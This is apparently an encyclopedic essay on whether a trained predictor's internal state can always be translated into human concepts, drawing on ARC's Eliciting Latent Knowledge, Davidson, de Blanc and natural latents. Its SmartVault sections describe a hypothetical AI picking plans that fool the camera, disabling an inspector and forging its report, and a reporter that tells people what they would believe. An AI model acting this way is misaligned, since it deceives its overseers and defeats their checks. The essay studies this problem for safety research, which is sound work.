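# Can a faithful translator fail to exist? Machine world models with no counterpart for human concepts

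## The question and the setting it comes from

In AI safety research, a faithful translator is a procedure that reads what a trained model has inferred about the world and restates it in terms people use. It is needed because a neural network learns its own way of representing things. When engineers train a network to forecast camera footage, they choose the goal of accurate forecasts, and the training process finds internal quantities that serve it. Some of those quantities may match human concepts such as "diamond", "room" or "the same object as before", but others may match nothing that anyone has a word for. Researchers disagree about whether a translator must exist for every such network, and their arguments draw on probability theory, computer science and the philosophy of language.

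The question took its present form in December 2021, in a long report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people want. In that report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that its forecasts depend on but do not show. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

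### The SmartVault

The main example in the 2021 report is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works it instead. The system's central part is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

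The search scores plans by their camera footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the lens, can score as well as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras but don't rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat those too, and because they would rather not run an arms race against their own machine.

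Christiano and colleagues propose to ask the predictor questions. They picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. A *reporter* is a second model that branches off before the video stage. It reads the predictor's *internal state*, meaning everything the predictor has computed about a situation before it outputs its forecast, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They expect the state to contain an answer because the forecasts are good. A predictor could hardly forecast what a sabotaged camera will show, they argue, unless the sabotage had left some trace in its computation. They use "knows" in this loose sense, without formally defining knowledge, and work from cases that leave little room for dispute.

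The reporter is hard to train because people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. A *faithful translator*, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, reports what the predictor has inferred. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. They agree wherever the footage does not mislead people, which includes all the training examples, but give different answers when a thief makes the footage misleading.

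*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing models for stricter oversight than they met in training, still introduces the problem with the same contrast. Most of the work since 2021 has gone into making training pick the translator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their formal set-up, a question names one variable in a model of the environment and an answer gives its value, so every question has something to refer to from the start. A proof about training cannot settle the prior issue of whether a human question has any counterpart inside a given predictor.

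### Two Bayes nets and a footnote

To describe what a translator would do, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of quantities, called nodes, connected by arrows. An arrow from "robber enters" to "diamond missing" means that the probability of a missing diamond depends on whether a robber has entered. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes pointing to it. Together, the rules assign a probability to every combination of node values. To use the net, one fixes the values of the observed nodes and computes the probabilities of the other nodes' values. Nodes that nobody observes directly, such as the location of a hidden object, are *latent variables*.

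The SmartVault predictor is modeled as a Bayes net that takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given, infers everything else, and reads off the rest of the video. Its other nodes may represent anything from "the diamond is in the room" to the voltage on a wire. The human observer is also modeled as a Bayes net, but with different nodes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network will be this tidy, but they see no reason why a messier one would make honest reporting easier.

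Christiano and colleagues hope that each node in the human's net is a function of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for where the diamond is, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers those coordinates, and sets the human's node to that value. It then answers the question from the human's nodes, as the human would. The function need not look natural. Christiano and colleagues remark that a translator might have to test whether the 38th node of the predictor's net equals the 187th to find out whether there is a diamond in the room.

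The position example is easy because "what is at this spot?" is already a human question. A predictor's *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, could be much further from ours. It might describe atoms where people describe solid objects, or large social patterns without reference to individual beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to count as a higher or lower level of description. In the worst case, they write, the net that predicts best may have no nodes for familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber".

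In the main text they say that some correct reporter should still exist in that case, but in footnote 15 they admit that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and no precise account of "why we should expect them to exist". Their argument is an intuition that the predictor's net and the human's both correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to go from the predictor to reality and from reality to the human.

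They then set the matter aside, because they are looking for cases in which a proposed training strategy plainly fails, and for that they need only cases where the right translation is obvious. They build one from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. They leave cases in which it is unclear what the reporter ought to do until some strategy survives the clear ones. That is a reasonable order of work, but it means they are still only hoping that the functions exist.

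### The test for existence

For a given question, let $s(w)$ be the predictor's internal state in situation $w$, and let $a(w)$ be the right answer. A translator for the question is a function $f$ with $f(s(w)) = a(w)$ in every situation. Such a function exists if and only if situations with different right answers always produce different internal states.

If $f$ exists and two situations share a state, $f$ returns the same answer for both, so their right answers must agree. Conversely, if situations that share a state always have the same right answer, let $f$ return that answer for each state.

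Two imaginary predictors show the test at work on the question "Is the diamond there?"

| Situation | Right answer | State, if the predictor stores what is at each position | State, if it stores only the coming footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal, camera working | yes | diamond on pedestal | footage of a diamond |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | no | pedestal empty | footage of an empty pedestal |
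| Diamond stolen, perfect picture fixed before the lens | no | pedestal empty, picture at lens | footage of a diamond |

A translator exists for the predictor that stores positions but not for the one that stores only footage, because the footage predictor is in the same state whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and left a perfect picture behind. No reporter can recover a distinction that the state lacks.

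Philosophers call this condition supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" and stresses the word "cannot". It is not enough that every A-difference seen so far has come with a B-difference. For the SmartVault, the verdict therefore depends on which situations $w$ ranges over. If $w$ ranges only over the training examples, where the footage never misleads anyone, the footage alone fixes the answer and even the footage-only predictor passes. If the range also includes a single undetectable theft, that predictor fails.

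The probabilistic form of the test replaces "every situation" with a probability distribution over situations. The state and the answer become random variables $S$ and $A$, and the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has the state is the conditional entropy

$$H(A \mid S) = -\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,\log_2 p(a \mid s).$$

The conditional entropy of the answer given the state is zero exactly when every state that can occur determines the answer. If the diamond has a 90% chance of being there given a particular state, that state contributes about 0.47 bits, weighted by how often it occurs, and the best possible reporter is wrong one time in ten in that state.

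A small entropy is limited reassurance. Suppose that undetectable thefts make up one situation in a million and that the state never registers them. The entropy is then about 0.00002 bits, but the reporter is wrong in every case the owner cares about. Worse, the SmartVault searches for plans whose footage looks good, so it may pick such cases far more often than they occur in the original distribution.

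The test also requires the true answer, which is stricter than requiring faithfulness. If a predictor is 70 per cent sure that the diamond is there, a reporter that says so is faithful. But some best-guess reporter always exists, because for any distribution over situations, among those that produce a given state, the share in which the diamond is there depends only on that state. Such a reporter is useful only if its guesses are more accurate than the best guesses from the footage alone.

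### Absent, unreachable, or no answer at all

Three situations can leave a person without an answer, and they call for different responses.

**The answer is not in the state.** The question has a right answer, but two situations with different answers share the same state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a perfect forger copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The two canvases must match in size, weight and colour, but they have different painters. No laboratory test of a canvas could show who painted it, even with perfect instruments and unlimited time, although a witness or a bill of sale might settle it.

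**A state can determine an answer that nobody can extract.** Suppose someone encrypts a laptop's disk and forgets the password. Only one password turns the data into readable files, so the encrypted data determine the contents, but searching for the password could take longer than the owner's lifetime. The existence test is satisfied, but that doesn't help the owner recover the files. Christiano and colleagues use encrypted text as an example of an inference too hard for any AI. It also shows that a state can determine an answer the predictor itself never worked out. A faithful translator only has to report what the predictor has worked out.

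**The question has no answer.** A bank account holds 100 euros after several deposits, and someone asks which of those euros came from her grandmother. This question has no answer even if the bank's records are complete. The test cannot be applied here because there is no $a(w)$ to compare.

It takes some care to tell which situation one is in. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and a person who asks it whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. They say the AI should still answer yes. In the person's model, the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If someone had slipped in a replica, the explanation would be different and "yes" would be plainly wrong. They consider only what they call narrow questions, whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone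 who understood what had happened.

Whether a translator exists also depends on which functions are allowed. The existence test allows any mathematical function, even a look-up table too large to store. If the translator must also run on a computer in reasonable time, or have a readable description, there may be none even when one exists by this test.

Five views on the matter recur. They are not all rivals, since one may hold for diamonds and another for chairs.

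1. A faithful translator must exist, because a good predictor and a person both model the same world.
2. Only some concepts are sure of a translation, roughly those that leave their mark on many separate observations.
3. A predictor can forecast as well as possible and lack the answer altogether.
4. A translator exists, but there may be no way to find it or write it down.
5. Some human questions have no answer for a translator to give.

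## The case that a translator must exist

The most direct reason to expect a translator is that a good predictor and a competent person are describing the same room. On this view, both get things right because something in each model corresponds to something in the room. The room then connects the predictor's quantities, however strange, to ours.

### Chaining two maps

In their footnote, Christiano and colleagues sketch a chain from the predictor to reality and from reality to the person. They think each half exists because some "real" correspondence with the world makes a good model's predictions good. Similarly, a surveyor's plan might record a house as a set of coordinates, while a postman's list records it as "the Schmidts". The two documents share no terms, but anyone can match the entries by going to the coordinates and reading the name on the front door.

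The argument doesn't need the two vocabularies to resemble each other, so Christiano and colleagues can still believe that a correct reporter exists for a predictor that has discarded every familiar node. They compare the situation to receiving the code of the simulation we live in, with a renderer that shows us walking around. A civilisation might take tens of thousands of years to work out the code from scratch. Given the code, they think people might find the right match between its parts and everyday things in a few years, and the match might be obvious once found.

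The difficulty is the direction of the maps. In the notation of the existence test, $s(w)$ is the predictor's state in situation $w$ and $a(w)$ is the right answer. A predictor that responds to the world gives a map from situations to states. The chain needs a map from states back to situations, and if several situations produce the state $\sigma$, going back yields only a set of them:

$$s^{-1}(\sigma) = \{\,w : s(w) = \sigma\,\}.$$

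The chain gives a definite answer only if every situation in the set has the same answer, which is the same condition as the existence test. If the answers differ, the chain yields only the best-guess reporter, which exists even for a useless state. So the composition argument requires a further reason to think that a good predictor's states are fine-grained enough to distinguish situations with different answers.

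An example from Christiano and colleagues suggests that even a mistaken theory can have words that refer to something, which makes the person's half of the chain stronger than it looks. They imagine an AI that explains flu by viruses, working for people who explain it by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, these people would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they use the word to describe. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues don't take the example further, since they think the miasma theory is too thin to support unambiguous statements.

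### What a good forecast requires

Christiano and colleagues also argue that a predictor could hardly forecast what a sabotaged camera will show without representing the sabotage.

Part of this case can be proved. Let $o(w)$ be the true probability distribution over the footage that follows situation $w$, and suppose the predictor always forecasts it exactly. The predictor computes its forecast from its state, so $o(w) = g(s(w))$ for some function $g$. Two situations with the same state therefore have the same $o$. So if situations with different answers always have different $o$, they always produce different states, and a translator exists.

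How far ahead a predictor forecasts affects whether it must distinguish a real diamond from a fake image of one. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who puts up a fake screen that later rips. While the screen is intact, the picture is the same as with a real diamond. A predictor that forecasts only the next second could be in the same state in both cases, but one that forecasts the rip cannot.

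The theorem, however, covers only facts that can be determined from the footage, so it excludes a theft that leaves no trace in any later frame. A fact can affect the footage and still not be covered. Suppose a thief cuts the camera's cable on one occasion and a fuse blows on another. Each event changes the footage, since the camera would otherwise have gone on showing the room. But if the two blackouts look identical from start to finish, a perfect forecaster of footage may be in the same state both times, even though "Did someone cut the cable?" has different answers.

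A defender can reply that the predictor has to work out the footage from the planned actions, whereas this argument treats the footage as its starting point. To predict a black screen, it must trace the actions to a cut cable, so its computation must include the cut cable. I think that is a fair description of how a person would make the prediction.

The claim is a guess when applied to trained networks, because the theorem doesn't rule out that a network could also go from actions to footage through regularities nobody has named.

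### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by the way they define their problem. They ask for a system that forecasts about as well as the original, runs in similar time, and never answers a question with $A$ when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer, $A'$, is better. In place of a formal definition of knowing, they list features that together would strongly suggest that the system knew better:

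1. The question is plainly about something in the world, call it $Z$, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers.
3. $Z$ has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The system understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.
5. $Z$ matters to the loss, the error score that training reduces. If $Z$ had been different, the best output would have been different.
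6. Some feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with $Z$, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss.
7. On the input in question, the output scores much better in the real world, where $A'$ is right, than it would if $A$ were the better answer, and it does so because of that same feature.

The sixth condition already contains a translator, or something close to one. If some feature of the computation correlates with the diamond's presence, then a procedure that reads the feature and answers "yes" or "no" accordingly is a reporter. If no feature does, the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is in this sense, and a wrong answer isn't the kind of failure that Christiano and colleagues are trying to prevent. A human question with no counterpart in the predictor therefore cannot be a counterexample to their proposals.

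This is a sensible way to define a research problem. They offer the conditions as signs of knowledge, not requirements for it, and allow that a case might meet all seven and still not look like knowledge. But the vault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is there, and a system can fully meet the definition while telling her nothing about thefts that its predictor never registered.

Correlation is also weaker than the existence test, since it allows rare exceptions, and the SmartVault's search may lead straight to them.

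The fourth condition does not by itself provide a translator. A predictor that can forecast what people would say about diamonds in any hypothetical case must have a model of the concept somewhere inside it. One could describe the present situation to the modelled person and record the reply, but only after someone had put the predictor's account of the situation into words, which is the translation we were looking for. If the modelled person gets only the footage, the result is a human simulator.

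### Davidson on schemes nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar position about minds in general. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he attacked the idea that other people might organise the world by concepts so different from ours that translation is impossible. He identified a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another, so a completely alien scheme would be a language in which we could translate no significant range of sentences.

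One quick argument against an untranslatable language is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but won't simply stipulate it, so he asks what could make something a scheme if we can't translate it. The usual answer is that it fits experience. He replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

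He then argues that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left. Without a translation, we cannot say what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true.

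A predictor whose forecasts come out right seems to have a largely true picture of the vault. Davidson would say that we have no reason to call it a picture of the vault, or to credit the machine with beliefs, if nobody could translate any of it. On this argument, a translator exists for whatever beliefs the machine has.

Davidson's argument has the same weakness as the definition of knowing. It limits what we may call a belief, but a machine may forecast footage very well without having beliefs. The argument is also about complete failure of translation. Davidson grants that a language may have simple predicates that no predicate of another language matches, and he thinks we can make sense of such local gaps because so much else translates. "Diamond" could be one of those unmatched predicates.

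His account of interpretation is more useful. Adapting a method of W. V. Quine's, he says that an interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which is known as charity. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently rather than misjudging where the mast stands. Suppose that some feature of a predictor is active whenever the camera shows a diamond, even when the camera is pointing at a photograph of one. A charitable interpreter would read the feature as a correct "the camera shows a diamond" over a mistaken "the diamond is there". But the footage is never misleading in the training examples, so both readings make the predictor right every time and charity gives the interpreter no reason to prefer either.

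### A world where the translation is clear

Christiano and colleagues chose the Game of Life as an example because its translation is clear. In this grid world, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in grids of 1,000 by 1,000. They infer objects from changes in these counts, such as an "A", which has size four and stays still, and a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally. They call whatever they cannot classify "active" or "stable".

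The predictor has learned the rules, and its state is a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. The predictor starts from a prior distribution, discards every history that conflicts with the counts so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. People do the same with histories of objects.

All questions ask for the probability that an object $k$ is at location $l$ at time $t$. Each familiar object is a precise pattern of cells, $c(k)$. The pattern for a D is the one that players of the game call a glider. The translator looks up the pattern and adds the probabilities of all the histories that contain it in the right place:

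$$P(k \text{ at } l, t) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\tau_t \text{ contains } c(k) \text{ at } l\big].$$

Here $\tau$ ranges over histories, and the bracket is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. The human simulator computes the counts each history would produce and reports what a person would conclude from them. Suppose someone builds a device whose counts rise and fall exactly as a passing glider's would. The translator finds no glider in the likely histories and gives an answer close to zero, while the simulator reports that there is probably a D.

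A translator plainly exists here, because a history of every cell determines where every pattern is. But Christiano and colleagues assume both halves of the chain, stipulating that the predictor has found the true rules of its world and that people's objects are patterns of cells. Even then, catch-all terms are awkward to translate. An "active" thing can have any size and grows and shrinks at random, so no single pattern corresponds to the term.

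But they built the example to show that the human simulator may be simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough. The translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the objects, while the rules people expect objects to follow grow more slowly. If the human simulator is simpler, a training process that favours simple reporters would select it.

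### Building the map from the models alone

Nobody can stipulate the link for a real predictor, so we would like to construct it by comparing the two models. Peter de Blanc, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a way to do this in 2011, ten years before the SmartVault. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* considers an agent that has a goal defined by the states of one model and then adopts a better model. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

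His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each reading in each state. $O_0$ is the old model and $O_1$ is the new one.

De Blanc looks for a stochastic map $\phi$, which sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. An agent with a utility function on the old states can then value a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and applying the old function. *REPL's and ELK*, an Alignment Forum post, proposes carrying a person's preferences over to a machine's model in the same way.

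He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the labels of their states. If the two models have identical structure, $\phi$ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality, which is another form of the composition argument. He also introduces a map in the opposite direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.

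The two maps should let each model simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. Start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, take action $x$ there, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model itself predicts, so $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree after translation. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

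$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the approximation $Q$ equals the true distribution $P$ and infinite when $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

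(His printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the matrices. This version follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tried it on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to be at the right end. Its first model of the corridor has four places, and its new model has five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs sent each end of the long corridor to the matching end of the short one, the second place to the second and the fourth to the third. It split the middle place almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two inner places of the short corridor. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as it should be.

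Translating there and back returns each state of the four-place model to itself at least 85 per cent of the time, which fits de Blanc's remark that the round trip nearly recovers the original information. In the five-place model, the middle place returns to itself only about 28 per cent of the time, because the old model has no middle. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

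### The tampered scene

Christiano and colleagues object that the method would fail in the case they care about. If tampered sensors make one scene look like another, the best-scoring map sends the tampered scene to the one it looks like.

A small vault example shows why. Suppose the person's model has two states: "there", in which the camera shows a diamond, and "gone", in which it shows an empty pedestal. The predictor's model has "there", "gone" and "gone, with a picture in front of the lens". The only action is to wait, which changes nothing. If $\phi$ sends the picture state to "gone", the person's model forecasts an empty pedestal while the predictor's forecasts a diamond, and the sensor term is infinite. If $\phi$ sends it to "there", the readings match, and the only remaining penalty is two bits, because translating "there" back does not distinguish a real diamond from a picture.

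The correct map still exists. It sends "there" to "there" and the other two states to "gone", but de Blanc's criterion doesn't select it. Christiano and colleagues note that he never claimed to solve the worst case. However, the example also weakens the composition argument, which relies on a "real" correspondence that explains good predictions. It shows that a correspondence can preserve every prediction about the camera and still be wrong.

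The person's model should arguably have a third state for a picture placed in front of the lens, since people understand that this could happen. With that state added, the correct map has no penalty, but the map that swaps "there" with the picture state has none either. The camera shows a diamond in both states, waiting changes neither, and the method does not use labels by design.

Adding an action whose result differs, such as sending in a guard whose report counts as a sensor reading, breaks the tie. The swapped map now gets the report wrong and is penalized. So comparing structures can find the right translation if the agent could take some action that would expose the trick and both models include that action. Christiano and colleagues discuss a human inspector of this kind, and in their worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

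### When the state keeps its inputs

A translator can also exist for a trivial reason. Let $x$ be the predictor's input, meaning the footage so far and the planned actions, and suppose that the state contains a copy of $x$ alongside whatever else the predictor has computed, $h$. If the answer is a function $F(x)$ of the input, then $f(x, h) = F(x)$ passes the existence test whatever $h$ is. A hard disk that only stores the video and the list of actions would pass as well. $F$ would contain all the inference about thieves and cameras, so the reporter would be repeating the predictor's work.

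Christiano and colleagues run into this problem when they consider rewarding reporters for reading early parts of the predictor's computation, before the predictor has produced any footage. A reporter with unlimited time would re-derive everything from the inputs. They therefore penalize the reporter for its own computation and for the computation that produced whatever it reads.

Their charge suggests a better test of whether a reporter is reading the predictor's knowledge, which is to compare the work needed to answer from the input alone with the work needed to answer from the full state. The hard disk's state saves no work, whereas the state of a predictor that has already inferred the theft may save a lot. This test makes the claim that a translator exists worth arguing about again, but also harder to prove, because neither the composition argument nor the theorem about forecasts accounts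 for how much work is needed.

Penalizing computation time during training can still favour the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that saves time by stopping as soon as it can tell what people will believe answers "safe" before it has worked out whether the diamond will be stolen.

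Another reply uses the sixth condition for knowing, that the feature must help produce the good forecasts. The function $F$ has no influence on what the hard disk does, so the hard disk knows nothing. In principle, one could check a real predictor by altering the candidate feature and seeing whether the forecast changes as it would if the diamond were gone, but Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to test their conditions in an arbitrary system. Under this condition, a translator is sure to exist only for facts that the predictor works out in order to forecast. Whether "the diamond is there" is one of them depends on how much that fact helps predict the footage.

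## The case that only some concepts are guaranteed a translation

A predictor is most likely to have counterparts for the facts it needs to forecast well. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this idea for two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. It gives two conditions under which the first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent's model looks like. A concept that meets both conditions has a translation into every model of the kind the paper considers.

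Wentworth and Lorell start from the problem, made famous by Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. They note that people, and even separately trained networks, often seem to arrive at similar concepts anyway, and ask when this has to happen.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the footage from two cameras or from one camera at two times. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda_A$, and Bob explains them with $\Lambda_B$. In the SmartVault, Alice is the owner with a question and Bob is the predictor. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible pair of observations.

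Each agent's latent must also account for everything that links the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. Given the value of the latent, the observations are independent:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

For example, someone who doesn't know a die's bias learns a little about the second roll from the first, because a six makes it more likely that the die favours sixes. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second roll from the first.

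A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each observation alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the observations are small patches from a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant because any patch shows it. The bias of a die is not redundant over single rolls, since one roll reveals very little, but it comes close if each observation is a batch of 500 rolls.

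A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each has a great many molecules, either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because chaotic motion has wiped out every other connection between the chunks, so someone who knows the temperature learns practically nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying the other.

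### Why the translation must exist

If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. For discrete latents, the proof takes five steps.

1. Fix any value $\lambda$ of Bob's latent. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\lambda$.
2. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent given $\lambda$.
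3. Alice's latent equals both functions, so under her model they always agree. Bob gives the observations the same probabilities, so they always agree under his model too.
4. Let $p$ be the probability, given $\lambda$, that $f_1(X_1)$ has some particular value. The functions always agree, so the probability that both have this value is $p$. They are also independent, so that probability is $p^2$. Hence $p = p^2$, and $p$ is either 0 or 1.
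5. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves exactly one possible value for Alice's. The function that sends the one to the other is the translator.

Intuitively, Bob's latent contains everything that links the two observations, so it must also contain whatever both of them reveal. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's.

### Why nothing weaker will do

The converse has an even shorter proof. Suppose that Alice's latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could set $\Lambda_B = X_1$, which mediates trivially because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also set $\Lambda_B = X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. These two requirements together are redundancy, so a mediating latent is guaranteed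 a translation if and only if it is natural.

The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary. Without it, a concept with no content would count as natural, because a constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, as one reader of Wentworth and Lorell's forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out.

The vault's owner doesn't need her concept to explain everything that links two recordings, though, and the proof of the translation doesn't use Alice's mediation. So for the owner, an answer has a guaranteed translation exactly when she could read it from either recording alone.

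An answer that fails this condition may still have a translator. The converse shows only that some possible Bob forecasts perfectly with a latent that does not determine the answer. The actual predictor may be a different Bob, whose latent includes the diamond's position among much else. To find out, one has to apply the existence test to that predictor's own states.

### Nearly natural latents and a biased coin

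Most real concepts meet the conditions only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version that allows for errors, which they measure in bits. The error in mediation is the information that $X_1$ still gives about $X_2$ once one knows Bob's latent, written $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B)$. The errors in redundancy are the conditional entropies of Alice's latent given each observation. With these,

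$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a forum post, proves it in a few lines of algebra. The uncertainty on the left has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even if Bob also saw $X_1$, which is at most $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1)$. The second is how much he would learn about Alice's latent from $X_1$. This can exceed what he would learn about $X_2$ from $X_1$ by at most $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$, which is small because $X_2$ nearly determines her latent.

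In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias.

The bias mediates perfectly, and the first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts this error twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, which they leave as an exercise, halves the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has less uncertainty than that about the first median, roughly 0.04 bits.

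Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For a fair coin, the median is equally likely to be heads or tails, even for someone who knows the bias, but for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time it is practically certain. As with the undetectable thefts, a small average error can hide a few cases where the translation is worthless.

### Temperature, diamonds and identical stones

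Temperature passes the test only when rounded. One chunk of gas doesn't determine it to unlimited decimal places, and two chunks will sometimes fall on different sides of a rounding boundary, as two batches of flips of a nearly fair coin do. The same reasoning applies across time. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a companion post for non-specialists, describes the average energy of a gas as a natural latent between its states at different times. Any model that explains how the gas now is related to the gas later must contain that average.

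Whether "where the diamond is" has a guaranteed translation depends on what people observe. If they have footage from two cameras on ordinary nights, each recording alone shows whether the diamond is on its pedestal, so the answer is redundant and the guarantee holds. If a thief may put a perfect picture of the diamond in front of both lenses, neither recording determines where the diamond is, and the guarantee fails. Both recordings still determine whether the cameras show a diamond, so that concept has a guaranteed translation, and it is also what a human simulator reports.

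Better observations would restore the guarantee. An exchange under the forum version established that redundancy over any two observations is enough, no matter how many others there are. A scale under the pedestal and a guard who handles the diamond could provide those two observations, if thieves can't defeat either one.

Under this condition, each observation alone determines the answer, so the owner could get the answer by looking at either one. A translator is therefore mostly useful before the observations arrive. Another reader described such a use, in which an AI gathers information about future observations and people read the redundant latent from the AI's latent without seeing the observations themselves. The same reader added that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine.

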